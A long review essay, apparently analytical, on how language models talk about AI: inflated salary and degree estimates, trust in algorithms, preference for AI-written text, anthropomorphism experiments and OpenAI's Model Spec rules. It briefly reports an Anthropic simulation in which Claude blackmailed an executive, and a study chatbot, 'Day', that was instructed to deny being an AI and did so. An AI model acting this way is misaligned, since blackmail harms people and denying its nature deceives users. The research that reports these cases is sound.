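This benchmark records the prevailing wage, roughly the going rate for an occupation in an area, which the employer has to match or exceed, whereas the models had to estimate the actual salary. If employers pay AI specialists further above the going rate than they pay comparable staff, the real premium is larger than 2.66% and some of the models' apparent exaggeration is accurate. The titles compared can also differ in more than the AI part, and "engineer" and "analyst" suggest different pay whatever comes before them. Trabelsi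 and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the word "AI", because the records contained too few pairs of titles that differed only in that word. The experiment shows that an AI title makes models expect higher pay, but it is less clear how much of the increase is a mistake.

### Degrees awarded by AI programmes

Models might overrate anything that sounds like high technology, so the third experiment compares AI only with closely related fields. Trabelsi and colleagues used US government records of how many degrees and other credentials each university programme awarded in a year. They matched 304 annual records from AI programmes with 304 from other computing programmes, such as computer science, networking and cybersecurity. The models estimated each year's number from the previous year's number and the institution's type, size and location.

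A percentage error would not work here, because 209 of the 608 records had an actual count of zero. The researchers therefore added one to both numbers and took the logarithm of their ratio:

e = log[(1 + ŷ) / (1 + y)],

where y is the actual count and ŷ the estimate. On this measure the models overestimated AI programmes by 28.5% relative to the matched computing programmes, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.8% to 46.3%. Suppose that a computing programme awarded 19 degrees and a model estimated exactly 19. A matched AI programme that also awarded 19 would then get an estimate of about 25, since 20 × 1.285 is 25.7 and the formula adds one to the count.

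The gap was larger, at 38.9%, in the comparison with computer science alone, although that test had only 84 records. It shrank to 14.6% among programmes with a record from the previous year. Much of the excess therefore seems to come from programmes without one, where a model has little information besides the subject. This benchmark is more reliable than the wage benchmark because it counts degrees, which is what the models had to estimate.

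Together, the experiments on pay and degrees are good evidence that model outputs express somewhat higher expectations of AI than the records support. This is evidence of hype but has little bearing on complacency. As with the questionnaire on AGI, high expectations are compatible with a belief that AI may end in disaster, and none of the three experiments included questions about whether AI is safe or good for society.

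### Trust in algorithms, and a taste for AI-written text

The evidence on whether language models trust machines over people is mixed. In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. Every model gave the human experts higher ratings on average, by between 5 and 31 points. Replacing "algorithm" with "LLM agent" (a language model that carries out tasks) widened the gap. A model that simply favoured machines would presumably trust them more than people, so these ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that models favour systems like themselves.

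The same models, which had rated people as more trustworthy than algorithms, then had to bet $100 on one or the other. Bo and colleagues showed them ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with what actually happened. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better one in half of the trials, so always betting on the better predictor would have meant choosing the algorithm half of the time. The models chose it in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance or criminals' reoffending. On heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

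Much of this changed within eighteen months. In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were far better at betting on the more accurate predictor, and their remaining lean towards the algorithm fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their trust ratings, however, had shifted towards algorithms. Only GPT-5's average rating significantly favoured algorithms, but all six models rated the algorithm above the human on more tasks than chance would explain. Both results are possible because an average also depends on the size of each lead. For example, if the algorithm were rated 5 points higher on 18 tasks and 10 points lower on the other 9, it would lead on two-thirds of the tasks with an average lead of zero.

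The ratings matter more for public opinion than the bets, because they are closer to what a user would read after asking whether to rely on an algorithm. In 2024 that user would probably have read advice to trust the human expert. By 2026 the advice would have depended more on the task, though it would still have favored human experts on subjective tasks. This pattern would be unexpected if the models always favored machines.

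Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for a different kind of favouritism by giving models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asking which to recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They also had people choose, to check whether the AI-written descriptions were simply better. The following figures are for descriptions written by GPT-4.

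| Item | Models choosing the AI-written description | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The gap for products is too wide to explain easily by the tastes of six people, but the other two gaps could depend on who was judging. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap for films disappeared (56% of models' choices and 57% of people's).

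The models share a preference for the way language models write. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices and found no detectable sign that each model also favours its own writing. Models picked their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than their general habits would predict, which could easily be chance, and the data make an advantage of more than about 5 points unlikely.

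A language model's preference for the style of AI-written text might affect what people read about AI, even though it isn't a favourable view of AI. A chatbot that searches the web may pick AI-written pages over human ones, and any slant in those pages would then reach more readers. This is a guess, since Laurito and colleagues tested neither web search nor news.

### How to measure an omission

Trabelsi and colleagues could check salary estimates against wage records. Researchers have no such record for how often an answer about AI ought to mention human dignity, but they can compare what models write with what people write in reply to the same question.

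Researchers would start by asking broad, open-ended questions, such as how AI will change everyday life over the next twenty years, without naming any risk or benefit. Each model should answer several wordings of each question many times, because single answers vary so much. People would answer the same questions at the same length. Coders would then mark the themes in each answer without knowing who or what wrote it. To test the worry about technological optimism, the themes should include human autonomy, human dignity, existential risk and technical fixes, meaning proposals to solve a problem with more or better technology. Finally, the researchers would compare how often each theme comes up in the models' answers and in people's answers.

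Most of the difficulty is in the coding rules. The sentence "AI should support doctors and not replace them" could count as a mention of autonomy, jobs or neither. A coder who looks only for the word "dignity" will miss an answer that objects to employers treating workers as data points. Two coders should therefore mark the same answers independently and report how often they agree.

Suppose that researchers do all this with 200 model answers and 200 human answers. The figures below are invented.

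| Theme | Model answers | Human answers | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human autonomy | 22% | 35% | −13 (−22 to −4) |
| Human dignity | 5% | 8% | −3 (−8 to +2) |
| Existential risk | 12% | 25% | −13 (−21 to −5) |
| Technical fixes | 65% | 30% | +35 (+26 to +44) |

These hypothetical models mention autonomy and existential risk less often than people do, and technical fixes more often. They also mention dignity less than two-thirds as often as people do, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance. A study would need about 1,050 answers from the models and 1,050 from people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Dignity is probably a rare theme in human answers too, and studying rare themes requires many answers.

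### 108 descriptions of 2050

The closest thing to such a study is a master's thesis from the University of Turku in Finland. Lantta (2025), in *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, collected 108 descriptions of the year 2050 from ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on one day in January 2025. The prompts were minimal, and each asked for a description of a possible, a probable or a preferable future in 2050. After the first answer, Lantta asked three times for a different one, because starting over each time had produced texts that were too similar. Most of the descriptions were bulleted lists, and their lengths ranged from about 200 to 800 words.

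The thesis is about religion and about secular ideas that people treat as sacred. Lantta looked for recurring elements in the texts, grouped these elements into six themes, each with its own keywords, and counted how many texts contained each theme. The percentages below are shares of either the 36 texts for each prompt or all 108 texts.

| Theme | Possible | Probable | Preferable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
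| Ethical, human-centred technology | 72 | 86 | 83 | 81 |
| Human purpose and potential | 58 | 50 | 83 | 64 |
| Transhumanism | 69 | 67 | 50 | 62 |
| Holistic spirituality | 39 | 31 | 64 | 44 |
| Harmony with nature | 31 | 14 | 61 | 35 |
| Traditional culture and religion | 25 | 33 | 47 | 35 |

Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In these texts it appeared most often as space colonies, but also as genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and uploaded minds.

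The top row of the table shows that four texts in five contained something about ethical technology, but Lantta warns against taking this to refute the claim that models neglect human concerns. Most of these mentions were brief asides in texts full of enthusiasm for technology. In a typical one, strict ethical frameworks ensure that AI serves humanity's best interests, which presents the problem as already solved. A coder who only counted mentions would record this as a concern, even though a reader would find it reassuring. A study of omission should therefore also record whether the answer treats the problem as open.

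Environmental activism was also almost absent. Lantta takes this as an indirect sign of technological optimism, because nobody would need to campaign about the climate in a future where technology had fixed it. Lantta warns that people who took the probable futures as fact might stop working on climate change because they expected technology to solve it.

Superintelligent or conscious AI appeared in very few of the texts. This surprised Lantta, because some experts expect superintelligence before 2050 and the chatbots' texts included much stranger things, such as a global network that lets people talk to trees. This scarcity is the best available evidence that the subject is not prominent in models' forecasts, although the models Kauk tested almost two years later gave a substantial probability of catastrophe when asked directly.

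The great majority of the texts were hopeful about the world as a whole. By contrast, in the studies Lantta uses for comparison, young people in Finland and the United States were often optimistic about their own lives but very pessimistic about the world's future. Still, in several of the texts only the rich could afford enhancements, in one a large movement of people rejected advanced technology, and in another people struggled to find meaning in a world increasingly shaped by AI.

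That comparison is weak evidence, because the young people answered different questions, some of them in the 1990s. It does suggest that a matched study would find models more hopeful than people, as Bojić and colleagues found with their questionnaire on AGI.

The table also shows how much a single word in the prompt can change the results. Harmony with nature appeared in 14% of the probable futures and 61% of the preferable ones, so a critic who had asked for only one kind could have accused the models of either ignoring nature or being obsessed with it. Transhumanism was less common among preferable futures than among probable ones, though it should have been more common if the models presented more technology as the answer to everything. With 36 texts per prompt, however, a fall from 24 to 18 could be chance.

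### Human dignity and autonomy

Lantta did not code dignity or autonomy as themes, though some of the quoted texts come close to them. In one, AI assists with decisions but leaves room for human creativity, empathy and intuition, and in another, people keep healthy boundaries with their devices. A generous coder would count both as mentions of human autonomy, but a strict one would exclude them because nobody in them is in danger of losing control over anything. We therefore can't tell from the thesis whether models neglect autonomy, and its figure of 81% for ethical technology isn't evidence that they do.

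*Values in the Wild* (2025) addresses the question less directly. It analysed real conversations with Claude and sorted about 3,000 values that Claude expressed into a hierarchy with five broad domains. The values centred on competent and supportive help for the user, along with ethics and concern for others. The frequency of each value is public, so anyone can look up how often respect for autonomy or dignity occurs, but these figures cover conversations on every sort of subject. A chatbot may carefully leave decisions to the user and still never mention autonomy when someone asks how AI will affect society.

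Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of everyday dilemmas in which models tended to put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. Nobody seems to have tested whether these priorities carry over to questions about AI, and advice on personal dilemmas is very different from forecasts about technology. If they did carry over, models would talk more about opportunities than about human relationships. Pew found that concern about losing human connection is more common among the public than among experts.

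There is very little direct evidence that models under-represent dignity and autonomy when they write about AI. No published study appears to have counted how often models mention either one in open-ended answers and compared the result with human writing, so the claim is a conjecture. The hopeful tone of the futures Lantta collected makes it somewhat more plausible, but those futures were also full of talk about ethical, human-centred AI, which is some evidence against it.

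### People leave things out too

Anyone who runs the comparison will have to choose the human baseline carefully. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI as We Describe It*, analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The coverage was generally positive and became more so over time. It seldom discussed the risks thoroughly and often reduced them to unreliable information. Risk received the least attention on TikTok and Reddit.

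A chatbot that praised medical AI and warned only about wrong answers would look normal compared with that material. But Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which news coverage of AI risks around the world leaned towards societal, legal and rights-related harms, and a chatbot that never mentioned rights would look negligent compared with that coverage. A researcher who wants to show that models neglect dignity could probably find a baseline that gives the desired result, which is a good reason to choose the baseline before looking at the answers.

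Opinion polls don't solve this problem, because respondents react to dangers the pollster has named. A chatbot's unprompted answer can be compared fairly only with a person's unprompted answer.

### Short answers and leading questions

Omissions can also have causes other than slant, such as brevity. Suppose there are twelve equally important things to say about AI's effect on society, one of them about dignity, and an even-handed writer picks among them at random. An answer with three points will mention dignity 25% of the time, and an answer with six will mention it 50% of the time. If the chatbots in a study make three points and the people make six, the chatbots will seem to neglect dignity and every other theme on the list, even if they have no bias. Comparing answers of equal length removes this problem.

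The wording of the question is another cause. Trabelsi and colleagues told the models to leave out caveats, so we can't conclude anything from the absence of warnings in those top-five lists. Many everyday questions also discourage caveats without the user noticing. A person who asks for the best AI tools for a small business wants recommendations and would find a paragraph on human dignity tiresome. Even so, that person reads about AI's uses and nothing about its dangers. If most questions about AI are this practical, people could see a very one-sided selection of text about AI even though each answer is a reasonable reply, and changing the models' attitudes would do little to prevent this.

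A model may leave a theme out of its answer because the answer is short or because it ranks the theme low. To tell which, researchers could ask models for the three most important effects of AI on society, then for ten, then for twenty, and note where each theme first appears. They would ask people to do the same. If dignity appears sixteenth in the models' lists and fifth in the people's, the models rank it lower than people do, and a word limit can't explain the difference.

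## How models describe themselves, and what readers conclude about machine autonomy

Users can draw conclusions about AI from the way a chatbot talks, even if they never ask about AI and it never mentions the risks. If it presents itself as a tool, they may conclude that AI does only what people tell it to do. If it talks like a person with moods and wishes, they may conclude that machines already have aims of their own.

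### The friendly assistant

In studies of 50 images and 58 texts that ChatGPT produced about itself, it repeatedly appeared as a friendly assistant. These self-portraits show how ChatGPT describes its own nature, but not how prominent the subject is in ordinary use. They are also poor evidence about the system itself, because a model trained to act as an assistant will tend to describe itself as one whatever goes on inside it.

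The theme fits OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes the AI assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI notes there that people sometimes use "agent" for more autonomous systems, but it usually prefers "assistant". OpenAI trains its models to follow this document, so the training may explain part of the theme. ChatGPT took a similar tone in its reply to the Cyprus Mail, when it denied having a will of its own.

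### OpenAI's rule on claims about consciousness

OpenAI's rule is that its models should not confidently claim or deny being conscious, so a flat "No, I am not conscious" breaks it. The models also should not raise the subject unprompted. If a user presses the point, the model should reply that whether AI can have subjective experience is a matter of debate. In OpenAI's approved sample reply to "Are you conscious?", the model explains that consciousness has no agreed definition and no foolproof way to detect it, says that it is uncertain, and asks what the user thinks.

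OpenAI describes the approved reply as a practical choice, saying that it matches what most scientists currently think, that researchers can easily remove it, and that it gives "a safer scaffolding" to people who are learning about AI. The last reason shows that OpenAI chose the reply partly for what it would teach the public. OpenAI doesn't explain why uncertainty is safer. Presumably a confident yes could encourage unhealthy attachment, and a confident no would teach people something nobody has established.

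The online commentator Diacoumis welcomed the rule as an improvement on flat denial. He argued that it better reflects what we know, and that training a system to deny its experience would be a serious wrong if the system turned out to be conscious. But a reply that is fair to the scientific debate may still mislead some people. A user who had never imagined that a chatbot might be conscious could take "I'm quite uncertain" as a hint that it is.

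OpenAI also classes the rule as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, which users and app developers can override through context alone. For example, a request to speak like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Similarly, a company could presumably use an OpenAI model to build a character that talks freely about its feelings.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the specification on 18 August 2026. The summary lists a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits but doesn't mention consciousness, so the rule on consciousness probably still stands. However, the update also included small changes that OpenAI did not list.

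According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to people. Only the second can directly affect public opinion. Neither concerns machine autonomy, since a system could work for days without human direction and without being conscious, or be conscious and able only to answer questions. A model can therefore follow OpenAI's rule on consciousness and still give users a poor idea of what AI systems can do on their own.

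### Too much autonomy or too little

Critics of human-like chatbots worry that people will credit machines with more autonomy than they have. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for this tendency. One is that people may have evolved to see intentions too readily, because mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal while the opposite mistake does little harm. Another is that, until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so fluent text suggests a mind behind it, much as two dots and a line suggest a face. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia" and think it may persist even when users know they are talking to a computer.

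Grammar may add to the effect. The verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and readers usually assume that a speaker means something. Freire and colleagues concede that such wording may only strengthen a tendency people already have.

Reassuring talk could produce the opposite mistake. A chatbot that calls itself just a tool may be right that it has no wishes, but the user may wrongly infer that it can't do anything nobody asked for. One risk OpenAI lists in its specification is an assistant deleting all of a user's files after a request to "clean up my desktop". An assistant with access to the files could do this by misunderstanding the instruction, even if it has no will of its own. As companies give models more tools and longer tasks, hearing that a model has no will of its own becomes less useful to the public.

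Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some operational autonomy, within objectives and limits that people have set. The term avoids both the mistake of overlooking the system's ability to act and the mistake of assuming it has human-like motives. The same person can make both mistakes. For example, someone may believe that a chatbot has feelings and never suspect that an agent built on the same model could delete their files. Correcting their belief about feelings would not make them aware of that risk.

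The concern about reassuring talk rests mostly on argument. Researchers have studied the concern about human-like talk more, and a recent experiment directly tested one version of it.

### Five reading packets

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. They collected 900 responses from US residents between January and May 2026 and kept 815. Most of those excluded had failed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI, read a randomly assigned packet of seven or eight pages, and answered questions again.

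Two of the packets explained language models, and two explained recommendation systems, which suggest products and videos. The packets in each pair had the same content but different wording. The human-like version used verbs that people associate with humans and presented the AI as the one acting. The plain version used more mechanical verbs or presented the AI as something people use. For instance, "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content".

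The fifth packet, "Doomsday", warned about AI. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which Claude blackmailed an executive. Its purpose was to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

The table gives average answers before and after reading, on scales spanning four points from lowest to highest. Higher numbers mean a more favourable view of AI's effect on society, more confidence in safety testing, and more agreement with warnings about losing control of AI.

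| Packet | Readers | Effect on society | Safety testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 2.20 → 2.33 | 2.14 → 2.32 | 3.17 → 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 1.84 → 1.97 | 2.07 → 2.34 | 3.23 → 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 2.13 → 2.23 | 2.22 → 2.38 | 3.19 → 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 2.05 → 2.09 | 2.33 → 2.46 | 3.18 → 2.49 |
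| Doomsday | 97 | 2.25 → 1.85 | 2.17 → 1.85 | 3.21 → 3.07 |

People answered different questions about losing control before and after reading, so the drop in the last column for every packet, even the doomsday one, doesn't mean the packets made them less worried. Before reading, they judged mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people would agree with the stronger statements whatever they had read, so only differences between the groups are informative. The questions about safety testing also changed, but the question about society stayed the same.

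### What the wording did

The human-like wording made very little difference. Ratings of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13 points among readers of each language-model packet. Agreement with the warnings about control fell by 0.29 points with human-like wording and 0.41 with plain wording, a difference in the direction critics would predict. For recommendation systems, the difference was smaller and went the other way.

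Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which here compare how probable the data are if the wording has no effect and if it has some. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and anything between a third and 3 as inconclusive. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control (7.1) and how much responsibility for harm people assigned to the AI (7.3). The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

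The evidence for no effect is weaker for language models alone. Seven of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect, but loss of control, the outcome closest to machine autonomy, was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.9. Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. They treated half a point, an eighth of the scale, as a small but meaningful effect. When they halved that figure to allow for subtler effects, only two of the 13 outcomes still passed the threshold for favouring no effect.

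The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect but much weaker evidence against a small one. A back-calculation from the published p-values puts the wording's effect on views of AI's impact on society at about 0.03 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.09. The experiment therefore can't rule out an effect of 0.1, the size that Shu and colleagues found for historical summaries. Hou and colleagues warn that small effects could still matter if very many people read such text or read it repeatedly.

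Another reason to be cautious about applying the result to chatbots is that participants read articles about AI by human writers, not first-person statements from an AI. A chatbot that says "I'd love to help" might affect people differently from an article that says a model "thinks". Most participants had also used chatbots before, and the impressions they already had may have weakened the effect of a few pages of altered verbs.

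### What the doomsday packet did

The doomsday packet lowered ratings of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points, a tenth of the scale. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. There was moderate evidence of little or no change in how much people blamed users and developers for harm, or in an overall measure of belief that AI will replace human workers.

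Hou and colleagues compared the doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, and found the result for loss of control inconclusive. This comparison probably misses an effect, because the questions became harder to agree with. Agreement fell by about 0.54 points on average in the other four groups but by only 0.14 in the doomsday group, which suggests that the packet kept agreement about 0.4 points higher than it would otherwise have been.

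The subject of the neutral packets also seems to have mattered. Readers' agreement with the warnings fell about twice as much after they read about recommendation systems as after they read about language models. Part of the reason may be that both language-model packets include the statement that nobody fully understands these models, which gave readers reason to agree when later asked whether AI may act in ways nobody fully understands.

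All this suggests that a chatbot's influence on views of machine autonomy depends more on the information it gives than on whether it uses human-like verbs. An answer that explains how an agent could misread an instruction would probably influence readers more than one that replaces "the system thinks" with "the system processes". The doomsday result shows only that a strong text can change answers within the hour, since nobody asked the participants again a week later. Participants also knew that the study was about their views of AI, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

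The packets also had little clear effect on how people wrote about AI. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. There was strong evidence that the wording of the language-model packets did not affect the count. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that the doomsday packet increased such phrases, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is below their own threshold, so the result is inconclusive.

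### A month with "Day"

Reading articles for an hour is a poor approximation of talking to a chatbot for months. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied a longer exposure in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*. They built a companion chatbot called Day on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and 22 adults talked to it over an average of 26 days, for about three and a half hours in total.

Day, a highly human-like chatbot, was instructed never to identify itself as an AI and to claim that it had a body, ate, slept and felt pain. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. The participants knew this was false because the researchers had told them at the start that Day was a chatbot imitating human behaviour.

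Among the study's 22 participants, average openness to friendship with an AI rose from 2.73 to 3.05 on a five-point scale. Three people who moved from "disagree" to "agree" account for six of the seven scale points in the net gain. Two others moved from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to Day. The researchers recruited the participants, paid volunteers with an average age of 24, through personal contacts. Being open to friendship with an AI is also different from believing that it acts independently.

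In interviews, half of the participants said that the chatbot Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Yun and colleagues had written that agenda, instructing Day to dig deeply into a subject in one mode and to get bored and change topic in the other. They showed participants these instructions at the end. All 22 saw their conversations differently afterwards, yet participants still spoke of what Day "wanted" or "decided". One thought the revelation didn't matter, because people can use a vacuum cleaner without knowing how it works.

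Human-like talk didn't always make Day more convincing. Five participants objected when it claimed to do physical things such as making coffee, and one said that an AI pretending to be a person would lose their trust. This is some evidence that people don't simply accept a chatbot's account of itself.

Participants were right that the chatbot, Day, was steering the conversation, but some mistook its developers' instructions for curiosity or boredom. Telling them only that Day was a tool would have corrected the mistake about its feelings but would not have mentioned the steering. Yun and colleagues suggest that chatbots should let users see their current strategy and stored memories on request. People could then at least see where a chatbot's apparent aims come from, although Yun and colleagues did not test whether this would change what people believe about AI in general.

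## Where the models' views of AI come from

Yun and colleagues wrote Day's agenda. A commercial chatbot's view of AI has more possible sources, and outsiders can inspect few of them. The model may repeat what people have written about AI, and preference training may have rewarded some kinds of answers over others. The developer may have included a view of technology in its model specification. The company running an app may have added its own instructions, and the model may be adjusting its answer to the person asking.

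Several of these sources can shape a model's views at once. It still matters which is strongest, because rewriting a specification would do little to correct a slant the model learned from newspapers.

### Human writing about AI

When a model puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the simplest explanation is that people have often written 10%. Journalists repeat the results of expert surveys and the guesses of famous researchers, and a model that learns to predict text will learn which numbers tend to follow the question. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts. This shows that some models had learned of such estimates, but it is a poor measure of how many relied on them, because a model can reproduce a familiar figure without naming its source, or cite a survey to support a number it would have given anyway.

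The models Kauk studied gave similar estimates even though their developers have different rules and commercial interests. This may be because the developers presumably train on much the same public text. But they also use similar methods of preference training, so we can't tell from the agreement alone whether the text or the preference training produced it.

Human writing might explain the hype as well. Zhou and colleagues found that coverage of language models in health was mostly positive, and a model that learned from such coverage would learn its tone. The inflated salary estimates in Trabelsi and colleagues' experiments could have a similar origin. The news covers machine learning engineers' salaries when they are unusually high, so a model that learned about pay from articles would overestimate it even if its developer had added no bias.

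An experiment could test whether a model's views of AI come from the text it was trained on. Researchers would train one small model on an ordinary collection of text and another on the same collection with the articles about AI replaced by gloomier ones. They would then give both models the same preference training and ask them the same questions. Researchers could afford this only with small models, which may not behave like large ones.

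Comparing models by release date is an easier but weaker test of whether their estimates follow the tone of the press. If they do, newer models should give different estimates from older ones, because they were trained on later articles. Kauk found no detectable link between release date and estimate. This is slight evidence against a close connection with the news, but not against the influence of a few figures that writers have kept repeating since 2023.

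### What raters reward

Preference training could produce a slant that nobody intended. In a common form of the method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one they will choose. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose that two kinds of answer are equally good except that one mentions loss of control. If the scores capture the raters' choices perfectly and the training runs to its optimum, then

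new odds = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β),

where the odds are those of an answer that mentions loss of control, q is the share of comparisons in which raters choose that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty.

If 30% of the original model's answers mention loss of control and raters choose those answers 45% of the time, that share falls only to 26% with β at 1, but to about 5% with β at 0.1. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how raters' mild dislike of a subject could almost remove it from a model's default answers. A mild liking would have the opposite effect.

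OpenAI's release notes offer some indirect evidence. In March 2026 the company announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer unnecessary caveats, and attributed the changes to user feedback. In May it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant would give fewer overly long replies. Neither change was about AI risk, but a warning about AI is a kind of caveat, and shorter answers have less room for one. Some warnings may therefore have disappeared because users wanted a brisker style. OpenAI has not said how often its models mentioned AI's dangers before and after these updates.

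Researchers could get better evidence by asking a model the same questions before and after preference training. Outsiders can do this with some models, because their developers release both versions for download. However, a model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "Is AI dangerous?", it may continue with more questions, as if completing a quiz. Researchers have to supply the beginning of a suitable document, such as an interview. The model's answer will depend on whether the interviewee is an engineer or a trade unionist, so they would need to try many openings. If, across most openings, the model mentioned loss of control often before preference training and rarely afterwards, the training would be the likely cause.

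### OpenAI's rule on optimism

Specifications are the easiest source to examine because developers publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec contained a rule headed "Be rationally optimistic", and its wording changed over time.

| Date | Guidance on optimism |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Be hopeful, without having to put a cheerful spin on things. Avoid false hope and don't downplay unpleasant information. |
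| 11 April 2025 | The sentence about a cheerful spin remains. |
| 12 September 2025 | OpenAI adds a sentence about humanity's history of innovation. |
| 27 October 2025 | The innovation and cheerful-spin sentences remain. A ban on sugar-coating stands where the warnings about false hope and unpleasant information had been. |
| 29 October 2026 | OpenAI retires most of its detailed guidance on style and keeps the rule on objectivity. |

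In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked for answers that were "generally hopeful and positive" but grounded in reason. In its example, a user wishes they were better at drawing. OpenAI approves of a reply that suggests practising one facial feature at a time, and rejects as too optimistic a reply that tells the user they are probably better than they think.

In the September sentence, OpenAI told the model to draw inspiration from how "progress and technology have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth" and to try to help continue that momentum.

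The writer Vauhini Vara criticised this addition in The Atlantic in December 2025. Briefly's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, which excerpts her essay, quotes her saying the addition "seems to chafe against" OpenAI's long-standing instruction to "assume an objective point of view". Technology has done harm as well as good, and its rewards have been unevenly distributed. Vara's opening example is an email from a relative, evidently written with AI, that praised her for balancing AI's benefits in an interview, although the views she gave there had been critical.

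OpenAI's best defence is the sentence about a cheerful spin, which was in the rule at least seven months before the sentence Vara objects to. The rule was also part of the style guidance, and the drawing example suggests that OpenAI was thinking about how a model should support someone with a task. Objectivity has its own rule. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes objectivity as the default, especially where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete, and gives the aim as helping people explore several perspectives. A model could follow both rules by encouraging someone who is learning to draw and staying impartial about whether AI will benefit society.

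This defence works for the original rule but not for the September sentence, which makes a claim about history. An objective model is supposed to present several views on questions such as whether technology has "consistently" created opportunity, but OpenAI supplied one answer in advance. Striving to continue the momentum of progress is also hard to reconcile with the section headed "No other objectives", which OpenAI added in the same update. Removing the warning against downplaying unpleasant information made the problem slightly worse, because a model can say everything without sugar-coating and still leave out the unpleasant part.

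Vara also called the September update "quiet", which is fair, since OpenAI's note on the update mentions expanded principles for the model's personality but nothing about innovation. However, OpenAI had already announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would stop writing a blog post for every update, and it publishes the full text of each version. Anyone could find the new sentence by comparing versions, although few people would think to.

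### Whether the rule could have caused the optimism

The September sentence can't explain most of the optimism researchers have measured, because most of it came earlier. Bojić and colleagues questioned their models in the winter of 2023–24, before OpenAI had published any Model Spec. In January 2025, eight months before the sentence appeared, Lantta collected hopeful descriptions of 2050 from Google's and DeepSeek's chatbots as well as OpenAI's. Even the email in Vara's essay dates from the summer before the September update. The sentence may have reinforced an existing tendency, or merely described one that OpenAI's staff liked.

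To measure the new sentence's effect, researchers could put the same open-ended questions about technology to models from before and after September 2025, both OpenAI's and other developers'. If the share of answers calling technology broadly beneficial rose by ten percentage points for OpenAI's models and by eight for the others, OpenAI's own changes could account for at most two points, and the new sentence would be only one of those changes.

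Other passages in the October 2025 version may matter as much. OpenAI asked the model to be humble "while not downplaying its own capabilities and potential". It also wrote that it expects AI to become a foundational technology for society, comparable to basic internet infrastructure. That remark is not an instruction, but it appears in an overview that OpenAI intends as useful context for the model. A model that learns from such a document could pick up OpenAI's expectations along with its rules.

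OpenAI has since rewritten much of the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of the style guidance because how the model answers should depend on the user's language, culture and preferences. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" are gone, and objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

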